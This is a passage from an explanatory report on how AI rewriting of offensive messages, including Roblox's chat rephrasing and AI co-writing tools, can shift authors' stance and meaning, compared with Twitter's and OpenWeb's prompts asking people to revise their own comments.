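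Many of these changes may have been tiny. Sentiment was scored from −1 to 1, and the car essays averaged 0.11, so a fall of 0.022 was enough for a typical essay to cross the 20 per cent threshold. Across all the texts, the average fell from about 0.13 to 0.11, which means Llama made mildly positive texts slightly more neutral on average rather than making them hostile.

The researchers looked for a bias towards positive language and concluded there was none. But in German versions of the short arguments, sentiment moved strongly towards positive. The German scores were calculated differently, as probabilities of each label, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the way sentiment shifts in calm English essays is a poor guide to how it shifts in other languages or in text that starts out angry.

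### Counting words and averaging their strength

A revision can contain more positive words than the original and still have a lower sentiment score. A lexicon count tallies positive and negative words separately, so both totals can rise. A sentiment score combines everything into one number, and many scoring tools also account for how strong each word is.

Suppose a draft calls self-driving cars "amazing" and "great" but the traffic "awful", and a tool scores these words 0.8, 0.6 and −0.5, an average of 0.30. A revision of the same length has four mildly positive words, such as "beneficial" and "promising", scored 0.3 each, and two mildly negative ones, such as "imperfect", scored −0.2 each. It has twice as many positive words and twice as many negative ones, but the average falls to 0.13. The revision would therefore seem more emotional to a researcher who counts words and more neutral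 to one who averages their scores.

Word lists also don't account for how a word is used. An essay that discusses accidents and safety at greater length is likely to contain more words from both the negative and positive lists, even if its author feels no more strongly about either.

Denser prose could also raise both counts. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models removed many pronouns and determiners (words like "the" and "this"). If these made up a fifth of an essay and a revision deleted half of them, the density of every other kind of word would rise by about 11 per cent. That could account for some, but not all, of an increase of 37 per cent or more in positive words.

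The two studies also used different models and instructions, so the way they measured sentiment may not fully explain why their results differ. Running both measures on the same revisions would show how much of the difference comes from measurement. The results may both be right, which is worrying for complaints, because a rewrite could contain many negative words and still turn fury into restrained concern.

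### Inferring the author's party

Rewriting can also change what a text suggests about its author. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, trained classifiers to identify the party of 710 members of the US Congress from their speeches. They then had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite the speeches with plain instructions such as "Rephrase the following text", and ran the same classifiers on the rewritten versions.

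The classifiers' average F-score fell from 0.664 to 0.591. Random guessing would score 0.490, so they lost about 42 per cent of their advantage over guessing. They also labelled more authors as Democrats, including many who were Republicans.

The classifiers learned from vocabulary and style, so a Republican speech could be classified as Democratic because it lost phrases typical of its party, even if it kept its position on a bill. Classifiers may also give odd results on a kind of text they never saw in training. The speeches cover more than a century, so if the Democrats in the sample tended to speak more recently, modern wording alone could make a speech look Democratic. Sourati and colleagues didn't ask people to guess the speakers' parties, so it isn't clear whether people would be misled in the same way.

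Of the content similarity scores that Sourati and colleagues report between originals and rewrites, 87 per cent were above 0.95. They take this as evidence that the rewrites kept the core meaning, which may well be true, but the scores did not reflect a change in political style large enough to mislead a classifier.

Text can also become calmer without taking a more moderate position. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compared comments in Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Comments became less toxic, while liberal and conservative authors moved further apart ideologically. Comments with signs of AI assistance tended to echo the view of the post they answered. The study isn't a test of rewriting, because it could only estimate which comments had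 AI help, and nobody knows what their authors would have written alone.

### Separating revision from softening

Models removed reservations, reversed a reason and weakened signs of the author's politics, even though the essays and speeches were not selected for being offensive and the prompts didn't ask for politeness. Some drift therefore comes from having a model revise text at all, and a detoxification system may cause it even when its prompt asks only for insults to be removed.

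None of these studies shows how large that part is. The closest to a direct comparison is a minor result from Ziegenbein and colleagues, who also tried CoEdIT, an existing text-editing model, on the same inappropriate arguments. The classifier accepted 32.0 per cent of CoEdIT's rewrites when the instruction was to make the text polite, and the same share when it was only to paraphrase. The paraphrases were less similar to the originals than the polite versions were (0.67 against 0.80).

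A plain paraphrase can therefore change how a classifier labels an argument as often as a request for politeness does, at least with this model. Spelling corrections may account for some of the change, because severe spelling mistakes count as inappropriate. An accepted rewrite may also have kept the author's stance, so the result is stronger evidence about tone than about opinions.

Instructions still make a difference. The grammar-only revisions without feedback changed the essays very little, and the version of LLaMA trained only on appropriateness lost positions that the prompted version kept. Developers could reduce drift by requesting narrower edits, although the "grammar" edit that reversed a reason shows that a narrow request doesn't always prevent it.

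A proper test would give one model the same offensive messages with different instructions, such as correcting the grammar, rephrasing, removing insults and being polite, and have people record the author's stance before and after each rewrite. The difference between rephrasing and removing insults would estimate how much of the change in stance comes from removing the offence. Without such a test, it is unclear, for example, how much of the fall in negative sentiment among the Arabic posts came from removing offence and how much would have occurred if the same model had simply rephrased them.

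## Roblox: chat messages rewritten before others see them

Researchers tested those models on stored text, so a bad rewrite misled nobody. Roblox, an online platform where people play games built by other users, uses software to rewrite messages during live conversations. It launched the feature, which it calls real-time chat rephrasing, on 5 March 2026. The platform averaged 132 million daily users in the first quarter of that year, according to Roblox's *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026), and 74 per cent of those who had completed an age check were under 18.

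### What players see

Before the change, one swear word could turn a whole message into a row of hash marks. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes the new procedure. When the filter detects profanity, an AI system rewrites the message, the other players see the new wording, and a notice tells everyone in the chat that the message was rephrased. The sender also "sees what is not allowed", though the company doesn't describe what appears on the sender's screen. It mentions no step for the sender to approve or refuse the new wording, so senders apparently learn of a bad rewrite no earlier than everyone else.

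Only profanity triggers a rewrite. According to Roblox's help page, the filter still blocks discriminatory speech, bullying, violence, sexual content and personal information. Many messages fall into more than one category. "You're a fucking idiot" is both profane and bullying, and the announcement doesn't say whether the system would rewrite or block it.

At launch, the feature covered in-game chat between age-checked players in similar age groups, and between those players and their trusted friends. Roblox told Ofcom, the UK regulator, that players aged 13 to 15 can chat with anyone from 9 to 17, and those aged 16 or 17 with anyone from 13 to 24. By the end of March, 51 per cent of daily users had passed the age check, so the feature could reach at most about half of them. In August, the help page also listed rephrasing under Friends Chat, which goes beyond the March announcement. Roblox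 lets adults swear in some restricted games, so the same sentence may appear unchanged in one game and reworded in another.

Roblox rewrites messages with a large language model. It told developers it was keeping the model "highly prescriptive" and limited in scope, according to Notebookcheck's *Roblox now rewrites profane chat in real time*. GamesBeat's *Roblox rolls out real-time rephrasing feature for profanity* reports that the model either removes the offensive word or phrase or replaces it with a milder one. This sounds like the local editing that mistakenly turned "a dumb comment" into "a thoughtful comment" in the English experiment. Roblox doesn't seem to have released the model, its instructions or a sample of its rewrites, so outsiders can't check how often it makes that kind of mistake.

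The result also depends heavily on the filter that runs first. Roblox uses small specialised models for most messages and passes the uncertain ones to much larger models that can take more context into account. When the old filter flagged a harmless message, other players saw hash marks and knew that something was missing, but with the new system they may see a reworded version of a message that needed no change.

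### Swearing for emphasis and swearing as criticism

Roblox's main example is "Hurry tf up!", which becomes "Hurry up!" The "tf" (short for "the fuck") adds impatience, but it isn't a judgement of anybody or anything. Removing it only makes the request somewhat less urgent.

The other example is a warning: "Watch out! There's a fkng monster on your ahhh!" Under the old filter, the friend saw only hash marks. Roblox doesn't give a rewritten version, but a good one would be "Watch out! There's a monster right behind you!" The model can simply delete "fkng", but "on your ahhh" is slang for "on your ass", meaning close behind you, so deleting both words would leave "There's a monster on your!" The model has to interpret the idiom to tell the friend that there is a monster and where it is. It doesn't have to preserve an opinion, because the message doesn't contain one.

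In other messages the profanity is the criticism. Here are two invented ones, with possible rewrites.

| Original | Criticism kept | Criticism weakened | Criticism lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This update is shit, it wiped all my coins." | "This update is awful, it wiped all my coins." | "This update isn't great, it wiped all my coins." | "I hope the next update has more coins." |
| "He fucked me over on that trade, don't deal with him." | "He ripped me off on that trade, don't deal with him." | "That trade was a bit unfair, be careful with him." | "That trade didn't work out for me." |

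In the first message, "shit" is the player's verdict on the update. Deleting it would break the sentence, so the model has to replace it with another negative, fairly strong word. The model also has to keep the mention of the lost coins, since they are the reason for the complaint and the part the game's developer could act on.

The second message accuses someone of cheating and warns other players about him. "Fucked me over" contains the whole accusation. "That trade didn't work out for me" is true, polite and on the same topic, but it no longer blames or warns anyone, so the next player may trade with him. A rewrite can also make the accusation more specific than the author did, as in "He stole from me," which is free of profanity.

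A fixed list of replacements would not be enough for a word like "shit", which means bad in "this update is shit", excellent in "this update is the shit" and belongings in "grab your shit". Roblox describes its method as matching restricted words to phrases that players use in everyday chat, which could work well if the model takes the rest of the sentence into account. The company's only before-and-after example doesn't test this, because deleting two letters is enough to clean up the message.

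### A polite message that still breaks the rules

The new wording appears under the sender's name, and everyone learns that it is a rephrasing. The original still counts as a violation of the profanity policy. According to Roblox's *Safety tools* page, users who repeatedly send messages that the filter catches get a warning first, then temporary blocks, suspensions or bans.

The notice lets players see that a message was rewritten, and the penalties give them a reason to stop swearing even though their messages now get through, but together the two rules put the sender in an odd position. Roblox holds players responsible for the words they typed, which the others never see, while the others respond to words the sender didn't choose. If the system turned the trading complaint into "He stole from me", the other trader could reasonably object, and the sender would have to explain that they never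 said that. They could send a correction, but in a fast game the chat may have moved on.

The notice shows that the original contained profanity, which may restore some of the missing anger. A player who reads "This update isn't great" next to a rephrasing notice can guess that the sender put it more strongly. But the notice appears for every rewrite, so readers can't tell from it whether the profanity was aimed at the update or how close the new wording is to the original. They may imagine something much worse than the sender typed.

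If a player reports a rewritten message as harassment, moderators could judge the sender's conduct better from the original and the recipient's experience better from the rewrite. Roblox doesn't explain in the announcement which version its moderators see, or whether a player who appeals a penalty can point to a bad rewrite.

### What the published figures measure

The announcement's two figures on players' behaviour come from Roblox's 2025 experiments with warnings and time-outs in text chat, not from rephrasing. Filtered messages fell by 5 per cent, and "consequences from abuse reports", presumably penalties that follow when one player reports another, fell by 6 per cent.

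Both the announcement and the press release attribute these falls to warnings and time-outs, but BriefGlance's *Roblox Deploys AI Chat Rephrasing Amidst Content Moderation Challenges* credits rephrasing and the improved filters. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox launches AI-powered chat system that automatically rephrases inappropriate messages* also misattributes a third figure, a 20-fold drop in undetected attempts to share personal information such as phone numbers. It credits the rephrasing system, whereas Roblox credits its upgraded text filter, announced the same day.

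The earlier results are a poor guide to what rephrasing will do. A warning interrupts the player and a time-out stops them from chatting, so both give players a reason not to swear. Rephrasing delivers the message, so swearing obstructs a player's chat less than it did when the filter replaced the whole message with hash marks. Players might pick up the politer wording, as Roblox hopes, or they might keep swearing because the software rewrites their messages for them. The 5 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, since a player in a time-out sends no messages for the filter to catch.

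Since the launch, Roblox has made one claim about results. Its shareholder letter for the first quarter reports "a meaningful improvement in relevant safety metrics" since the rollout of an AI chat filter that rewrites some messages and is better at detecting personal information. The letter doesn't name the metrics or give a number, and the claim covers both functions, so the improvement could come entirely from better detection of personal information. In its letter for the second quarter, Roblox (2026) gives figures for several other chat features. There doesn't seem to be any published figure on how often the rewrites keep the sender's meaning or on whether players are satisfied with them.

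A safety metric would probably not detect rewrites that change a message's meaning. Roblox's long-term aim is to eliminate the hash marks, and every rewrite removes some, whether or not it is faithful. The rewrite "That trade didn't work out for me" counts as a success if the company tracks hash marks, visible profanity or complaints about rude messages. The standard research score has the same weakness, but nobody has reported even a similarity score for Roblox.

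Even a small error rate could affect many people. Global Chat, which connects players of the same game across different servers, carried an average of 30 million messages a day in June. If the system rewrote 1 per cent of them and 5 per cent of those rewrites lost the author's point, it would misrepresent 15,000 messages a day on this feature alone. Both rates are hypothetical, and only Roblox has the data to measure the real ones.

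Comparing chat before and after March wouldn't show much about the effect of rephrasing, because Roblox kept changing other things. It made age checks compulsory for chat in January, which reduced how much people talked, then added Global Chat in May and new account types for children in June. Roblox could avoid this problem with a randomised trial that gives some chats rephrasing and others the old filter. It could also show a sample of senders their original message next to the rewrite and ask whether the new version says what they meant. This would be much easier for Roblox than for an academic team, because Roblox could ask senders while they are still online.

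Such a trial would have to cover more than English. Roblox supports rephrasing in every language that its automatic chat translation covers, but that doesn't mean it works well in all of them. In November, Al Shouk (2026) reported in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* that the platform can detect up to 98 per cent of attempts to share personal information in English chats, but that its tools for Arabic remain inadequate. Roblox has disabled chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates. These are detection problems, but the system can only rewrite what it detects. Good results in one language may not carry over to another, or even to another variety of the same language, as GPT-5's rewrites in formal and dialectal Arabic suggest.

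### The argument over rephrasing

Roblox's case is strongest for messages like the monster warning. The friend can't read a warning that has been replaced with hash marks, so almost any readable version is better for both players. If most swearing in games is of this kind, which seems plausible, most rewrites will do little harm and some good. The company also argues that players can learn from a rewrite what they could have typed, while they learn only to stop from hash marks. Members of its Teen Council, young users it consulted during development, agree. One of them, Jordyn, calls rephrasing "a middle ground between player requests and necessary safety standards". Roblox chose these quotations for its own announcement, so they show that some teenagers like the idea but not how common that view is.

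Instead of rewriting a message or blocking all of it, the filter could hide only the offensive word. "This update is ####, it wiped all my coins" keeps the complaint and shows exactly where the software intervened. Readers can often guess the hidden word, which is a drawback on a platform with so many children, and the hash marks don't suggest a better one. But the rest of the message stays as the author wrote it. A platform can also ask authors to revise their own messages, as Twitter and the comment platform OpenWeb have done.

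Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, lets readers turn on a filter that hides insults, slurs, sexual language and severe profanity. It is off by default. The filter doesn't supply new wording, so a reader may miss part of a message but won't attribute a made-up opinion to its author. An optional filter would suit Roblox less well, because young children can't be expected to find the right setting, although a parent or the platform could choose it for them.

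Roblox has also added a way to avoid rewriting. In July it introduced Quick Words, preset messages for coordinating play, and players were soon sending more than five million a day. Because players pick the message themselves, the software doesn't have to infer what they meant. Presets suit messages like "Hurry up!" and the monster warning, where the exact words hardly matter, but they are less useful for explaining what went wrong with a trade.

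Critics mostly object that the rewritten messages are no longer the sender's own words. Notebookcheck doubts whether the system can keep the sender's intent without "odd or patronizing rewrites". In Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat*, Glyn Moody accepts that parents may welcome the feature but calls it a "dangerous proof of concept". Moody imagines a government or company using the same method to move people's posts "away from controversy towards conformity" and showing the altered version only to others, so that the author never finds out.

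Roblox's notice directly guards against this, and Moody gives no example of anyone covertly rewriting users' posts. The closest comparison in the article is with Chinese chatbots that censor their own answers, but those answers never belonged to a user. Still, Roblox chose to include the notice, and the same technology could rewrite live chat without one. A platform could also extend the rewriting from swear words to opinions by changing an instruction. In its first-quarter shareholder letter, Roblox already describes the purpose more broadly than it did at launch, as turning "certain messages" into "safer, more age-appropriate versions".

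There is little good evidence of what players think. Readers' comments under the Techdirt article are mostly hostile to the feature. One parent argues that children will learn that abusive people don't exist and that abusing others has no consequences. The sender still risks a ban, which partly answers the second point, but a child who reads only polite versions may not realise how hostile another player is. Another commenter says that Roblox has merely invented sed, an old program for finding and replacing text. At least one defends the feature, citing a Latin maxim that misuse of a thing is no argument against its proper use. These commenters are a few readers of a technology policy blog and may never have used Roblox chat.

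Some players may change how they write to avoid having their messages rephrased. In a guide for players, *AI will decide your Roblox chats now* (Eliaçık, 2026) lists avoiding sarcasm as one way to do this. This is the site's own advice, not a Roblox rule, and nothing in the company's description suggests that sarcasm without profanity triggers a rewrite. But a player who isn't sure how the system will treat a joke may decide not to make it, and comparing original messages with their rewrites wouldn't show this.

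## Twitter and OpenWeb: what people change when asked to revise their own comments

Roblox chooses the new wording for its players. A few years earlier, Twitter and OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for news sites, left the wording to the person commenting. When their software flagged a comment, it prompted the person to reconsider it before posting. How people responded is an obvious comparison for a machine's rewrite.

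### Twitter's prompts

In 2020 Twitter began testing a prompt that appeared when somebody was about to send a reply containing insults, strong language or hateful remarks. The person could edit the reply, delete it or send it unchanged. Twitter introduced the prompts more widely in May 2021 and admitted that early versions sometimes interrupted people unnecessarily, because the software often couldn't distinguish offence from sarcasm or friendly banter. The BBC's *Twitter tells users to be nice and think twice before replying* reports that 34 per cent of people in the tests revised their reply or didn't send it, and that people wrote 11 per cent fewer offensive replies after their first prompt.

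If the 11 per cent figure comes from comparing the same people before and after their first prompt, some of the fall would have happened anyway. People get that prompt when they are angry enough to write something offensive, and most of them will calm down whether or not they see it.

A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Matthew Katsaros and a team at Twitter showed the prompt to some people who were about to post something offensive and withheld it from a control group. Twitter says the study, conducted in late 2021, covered more than 200,000 prompts. *Key to Kindness* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) reports that users in the study deleted 9 per cent of the flagged tweets and revised 22 per cent. They sent the other 69 per cent unchanged, so most of the offence would have remained even if every revision had been polite.

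People who saw the prompt also went on to write fewer offensive tweets than the control group, and their flagged tweets drew fewer offensive replies. Part of the drop in replies may have occurred only because some people deleted their flagged tweets, so nobody could reply to them.

The researchers used a codebook, a list of categories with rules for applying them, to compare the text each person first proposed with the text they posted. Some people removed profanity, while others swapped one attack for another, disguised a word, or added an attack. The examples below are invented revisions of "This timetable is shit and whoever wrote it is a moron."

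| Type of revision | Posted text | Offence | Stance towards the timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity removed | "This timetable is awful and whoever wrote it is a moron." | reduced, but the insult stays | against |
| Attack swapped | "This timetable is shit and whoever wrote it is a clown." | about the same | against |
| Word disguised | "This timetable is sh1t and whoever wrote it is a moron." | about the same | against |
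| Attack added | "This timetable is shit and whoever wrote it is a moron, like everyone else at the council." | increased | against |

The author still opposes the timetable in all four rows. But "This timetable could be improved and whoever wrote it is a moron" loses most of the criticism along with the profanity. It would be in the same category as the first row in a codebook that sorts revisions by how the offence changed.

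### OpenWeb's study

OpenWeb ran its test from May to July 2020 on sites including AOL, Salon, Newsweek, RT and Sky Sports. Simon's *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions*, the company's original report, covers about 400,000 comments by 50,000 people. OpenWeb's moderation software and Google's Perspective together picked out risky comments. The commenters then saw a message such as "Some members of the community may find your comment offensive. Try again?", as quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Can artificial intelligence encourage good behavior among internet users?* (2020). They could edit the comment once, or post it unchanged and accept the moderation system's decision. A control group saw no message.

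Lang, in *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to “Nudges”*, later gave figures for January 2021, when the feature ran on 41 publishers' sites and flagged 1.9 million comments. The table shows what people did after a prompt, in per cent.

| | Revised | Posted anyway | Reposted to test the system | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | 22 | 69 | not reported separately | 9 |
| OpenWeb, 2020 | 34 | 36 | 18 | 12 |
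| OpenWeb, January 2021 | 33 | 30 | 16 | 21 |

The third column counts people who refreshed the page and posted again, or who put the comment in as a reply to another one.

OpenWeb's commenters revised more often than Twitter's users, perhaps because OpenWeb could still reject their comments, while Twitter sent a reply whether or not the author revised it.

Of the OpenWeb users who edited in 2020, 54 per cent produced a version that the software no longer rejected automatically, or about 18 of every 100 people who saw a prompt. This may overstate the success rate, because a comment counted as a success even if it went to a human moderator, who could still reject it.

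OpenWeb staff also read hundreds of edited comments and sorted them by type. In 45 per cent, the commenter had removed or replaced the offensive part, and in 8 per cent they had rewritten the whole comment, according to OpenWeb's *Can machines change human behavior?* (2020). Inquirer Technology adds that 25.8 per cent tried to fool the software with misspellings or extra spaces. This can't be a share of everybody who saw a prompt, as the article implies, because only 34 per cent edited at all and more than half of them made one of the other two kinds of change, which leaves at most 16 per cent. If it is a share of edits, about 9 of every 100 flagged comments came back with the offence disguised. Some of these may have got past the software and counted towards the 54 per cent.

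OpenWeb tested its own product and used its own moderation system to decide which comments were acceptable. It published the results in a press release that also announced it was extending the feature to its whole network. It reports a 12.5 per cent "lift" in civil and thoughtful comments and an approval rate 2 to 4 per cent higher among people who received prompts, but gives no margins of error. It also kept adjusting the messages during the test according to how people responded. The 400,000 comments include those from the control group and those that the software never flagged, and the company doesn't give the number of prompts in the 2020 test. The shares in the table are easier to believe than the claimed benefits, because a company promoting the feature would have little reason to invent the finding that about two-thirds of people didn't edit.

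The share who gave up rose from 12 to 21 per cent between the two sets of figures. Lang takes this as a sign that the prompts deter trolls, spammers and people having a bad day. But somebody with a real grievance may also close the page when software flags their tone, and the site then loses the complaint. Lang says OpenWeb would need to assess users' intent, through surveys and further study of the edits, to interpret the results properly.

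### What the edits did to people's opinions

Simon prints a few comments before and after editing. One commenter changed "obama is a pos liar" to "obama is a liar" ("pos" is short for "piece of shit"). This local edit removes an insult but keeps the accusation at full strength. A model told to be respectful might well have weakened the accusation, for example by writing that Obama had not always been accurate.

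Another commenter, who thought that regulations couldn't stop Chinese imports, replaced "crap" with "stuff". Simon classifies this as replacing the offensive element, but the commenter also deleted a jab at Democrats, "Dems of course will call you a racist", while keeping the view about imports. Perhaps the commenter thought the software had flagged the jab, or decided it wasn't worth making.

People who rewrite their comments from scratch can produce something completely different. One replaced a string of personal abuse with "Waters you're headed to hell!!", probably aimed at the US politician Maxine Waters, which contains less abuse but is just as hostile. Another had accused Democrats of using race to avoid argument. After the prompt, they dropped the subject and told the site to take its "censor-ship and stuff it". Comparing the two texts would show an enormous change in target and intent,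 but it isn't drift, because the commenter chose it.

The main advantage of self-revision is that the published words are the author's own. Authors may soften a criticism, drop it or make it worse, but they know what they have published. However, a lot of offence remains. For every 100 people who saw an OpenWeb prompt in 2020, about 18 edited their comment enough to pass the software's check and 12 gave up. The other 70 posted it anyway, resubmitted it or made an edit that didn't work. When GPT-4o rewrote Chinese complaints, it left only 18 of every 100 toxic, though it made another 15 over-polite. The texts, languages and classifiers differ, so the size of the gap means little, but a machine that rewrites every flagged message will remove more offence than a request that people can ignore.

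### The missing baseline

Neither Twitter nor OpenWeb seems to have measured whether people's stance changed when they revised their comments. The studies show how often people edit and what happens to the offence, but not how much criticism people give up when they clean up their own language. That figure is needed to judge how much criticism automatic rewriting removes.

At least 32 per cent of the Arabic posts labelled negative lost that label in GPT-5's standard Arabic versions. How much of this change is due to the model depends on how often posts lose the label when people clean up their own. A hypothetical rate of 30 per cent would mean the model does roughly what people do, while a rate of 5 per cent would mean most of the change comes from the model. Either rate could be close to the truth. The students who revised their own essays hardly changed the emotional vocabulary, but their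 essays were calm to begin with and nobody had asked them to be more polite.

Twitter and OpenWeb could use data they have already collected to compare how stance changes when people revise their own comments and when a model rewrites them. People could judge the author's stance in each draft, each posted version and a model's rewrite of each draft, without knowing which was which.

Such a comparison would still have two weaknesses. Only a minority of people revise, and they may care less about their exact words than the people who post unchanged, so their edits could overstate how much softening the average author would accept. The draft also doesn't always reflect what the author thinks. Warner and colleagues interviewed people after testing a phone keyboard that warned them about toxic messages, and found that some type "phantom messages" to vent their anger, without ever sending them.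 Even a draft that someone tries to send may be harsher than their considered view, so a version they tone down after a prompt could be more accurate.

A short question after posting would show whether people revised their comments because they had reconsidered their words or only to get past a filter.

### Whether asking changes behaviour

The same keyboard experiment partly supports, with independent evidence, the companies' claim that prompts work. Warner and colleagues had 575 people write messages in imitations of Twitter and WhatsApp. The keyboard used Perspective to score what they typed and showed a warning when the score passed 60 per cent. Eight groups each saw a different warning design, and a control group saw none. Some warnings appeared during typing and others after the person pressed send, and half of the designs imposed a 30-second restriction. Every design reduced toxicity,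 but the restriction annoyed people. Among the designs without it, warnings during typing worked better but raised more privacy concerns, because they also reacted to text that people typed but never sent. The conversations were simulated, so participants were not arguing with real opponents.

Changing what readers see seems to have much less effect on how people write. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each trial had 100,000 participants, and software hid offensive content from half of them. In the second trial, this cut their views of offensive posts by 95 per cent, but they visited the site about as often as before and wrote about as much offensive content. The trials were large enough to detect very small effects.

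Rewriting posts in transit also cleans up what readers see, but the Nextdoor results suggest that a cleaner feed won't by itself teach people to write more politely, although hiding a post isn't quite the same as showing a polite version of it. If rewriting does change people's habits, it is more likely to do so because authors notice the correction, as they would a prompt or one of Roblox's warnings. In that case, covert rewriting would lack the educational benefit as well as the author's consent.

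### What happened to the prompts

OpenWeb planned to extend its prompts to more than 1,000 publishers, and Lang wrote in 2021 that Instagram and YouTube had built their own versions. In June 2022 Twitter was still working to improve its prompts. Four months later the company changed hands. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reported in *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* that the new owner cut the number of safety engineers by 80 per cent. It isn't clear whether X, as Twitter is now called, still shows the prompts.

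Much of this research, including OpenWeb's test, the keyboard experiment and the second Nextdoor trial, relied on the Perspective classifier. Google's Jigsaw unit will switch Perspective off on 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, warn that the closure will leave results that can't be reproduced and benchmarks that can't be updated. Researchers could measure stance without Perspective, but they would need the unpublished first drafts, which belong to the platforms.

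## What authors say about AI versions of their own messages

Twitter and OpenWeb asked people to reword their messages themselves. Software can also write the new version and let the author accept, edit or refuse it. Several research teams have asked authors what they think of these AI versions. Most of these authors were writing civil text, so their answers apply only partly to angry complaints.

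### Their own thoughts in a different tone

In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2026) had 550 people reply to two posts that questioned Covid-19 vaccines. One post cited statistics and the other told a personal story, and neither was hateful. The researchers screened out people who thought the health risks of vaccines outweigh the benefits, so most participants were probably arguing for a view they held.

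About a quarter of the writers wrote alone. The others could use Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, in one of three ways. "Guided" writers had buttons that gave them a hint or made their draft clearer, more vivid or more substantial. "Unguided" writers typed requests into a chat window. Writers in the rewriting group finished a draft first, and the model then offered a more persuasive version. The help was optional, and the writers decided what to submit.

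Afterwards, they rated their final reply from 1 to 7. The effectiveness score averages their ratings on qualities such as "persuasive" and "logical". The other two scores measure how far they agreed that the reply reflected "my genuine tone" and "my genuine thoughts".

| How people wrote | Effectiveness | Genuine tone | Genuine thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5.69 | 6.28 | 6.35 |
| Guided help | 6.07 | 5.77 | 6.24 |
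| Unguided help | 5.98 | 5.83 | 5.91 |
| Rewriting | 6.16 | 5.74 | 6.18 |

With all three kinds of help, people thought their reply was more effective but sounded less like them. Only the unguided writers gave a clearly lower rating for how well the reply expressed their genuine thoughts. Tone ratings were about half a point lower with help, though even people who wrote alone didn't give their own tone the top rating. The averages leave out 31 people who had access to the model and never used it. Some may have refused because they cared most about their own wording, so the averages may miss the strongest objections.

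The small differences in scores for genuine thoughts don't rule out a real loss. In replies to the statistical post, the rewriting group scored 0.27 lower than people who wrote alone, but the margin of error ranges from 0.61 lower to 0.06 higher.

The rewriting group's final replies also contained a lot of new material, growing on average from 55 to 91 words and from 2.5 to 4.0 factual claims. The authors still mostly agreed that the replies reflected their genuine thoughts, so they seem to have counted any argument they agreed with, even if they hadn't written it. That is reasonable for someone who wants better evidence for their own side, but it is less reassuring about the Arabic rewrites, because the original authors never had a chance to reject the claims that models added.

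Asking about tone and thoughts separately shows what kind of change an author has noticed. An author can still defend the claims in a message that has lost only their tone, but if it no longer reflects their thoughts, they would be publishing a view they don't hold. Researchers who ask only these two questions might still miss a change of intent. The passenger who called the bus timetable useless probably agrees that it should include an earlier bus, so they could truthfully say that the polite suggestion reflects their thoughts, even though they meant to complain and the new version doesn't. To detect this, researchers would have to ask whether the new version does what the author wanted the message to do. Such a change was unlikely in this experiment because the task was to argue against the post and the model had instructions to help.

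Li, Bae and colleagues conclude that authors care less about tone than meaning, because ratings of genuine thoughts predicted willingness to post a reply and ratings of genuine tone didn't. But the evidence for a difference is weak. The standardised effects of genuine thoughts were 0.10 and 0.11 for the two posts, compared with 0.04 and 0.06 for tone, and the margins of error overlap heavily. Effectiveness had a much larger effect, at 0.36 and 0.28. Tone may also matter more to somebody who is complaining than to somebody correcting a claim about vaccines.

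### Sympathy the author didn't feel

Replies to real hate speech are a harder test because they often express anger. In *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (Schmidt and Koch, 2026), ten people each chose three of eight hateful statements and answered them on their own. They then answered the same three with a browser extension. They had to enter their own ideas first, and then a Llama model offered three suggestions, which they could edit before choosing a final reply.

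Ten people from the researchers' own networks rated each assisted reply on five statements. They gave the least favourable ratings to the statement that the style and tone matched "how I would naturally write". Most ratings were positive for whether the reply reflected their thoughts, feelings and values. The larger vaccine experiment found the same pattern, but a sample this small, drawn from the researchers' own contacts, doesn't add much evidence for it.

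The interviews with five of them are more useful because they suggest a cause. Participants found the suggestions generic, and when they asked for a sarcastic or judgmental reply, the model often didn't provide one. One participant disliked "textbook phrases" such as "I understand where you're coming from", objecting, "No, I don't understand." The extension's prompt told the model to show understanding of the hateful writer's feelings and to prioritize this guideline over the user's own input. Besides softening the tone, the phrase attributes to the user an attitude that this participant didn't have.

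Other participants welcomed the restraint. One admitted to being "not really nice" in replies on social media and thought the tool would help. Four people were more willing to post replies written with the tool under their own name than their unaided replies, two were less willing and four were equally willing.

The interviewees linked their sense of control to supplying the idea, choosing between suggestions and making small edits. One felt they were "carrying the whole responsibility" for a reply because it was based on their idea, although they hadn't written every sentence. Writing this way took longer, with an average of 3.9 minutes per reply compared with 2.5 minutes alone, even though people using the tool were answering the same statements for the second time. Players in a fast game couldn't spend that long on a chat message.

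### DeMod and people's own flagged posts

In both of those studies, the researchers chose what people wrote about. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested *DeMod*, a tool that people could use on their own posts. It checks a post before it is published on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. It highlights offensive words, explains the problem and can simulate how a friend or a stranger might react. If the user asks, it also writes a new version, and the user decides whether to send that version to Weibo's editing box for publishing.

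DeMod tries to imitate the user's style in three steps:

1. It finds inoffensive posts in the user's history and replaces important words with similar offensive ones, which gives it pairs of offensive and inoffensive posts.
2. It shows GPT-4 these pairs in reverse order, as examples of how to clean up a post in this person's style.
3. It checks the new version for offence and rewrites it again if necessary.

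None of these steps checks whether the rewrite keeps the author's attitude. The examples may even train the model to soften it. Each "clean" post is one the user wrote without being offensive, perhaps in a calm mood, so the model gets no examples of how this person writes when they are angry but not insulting.

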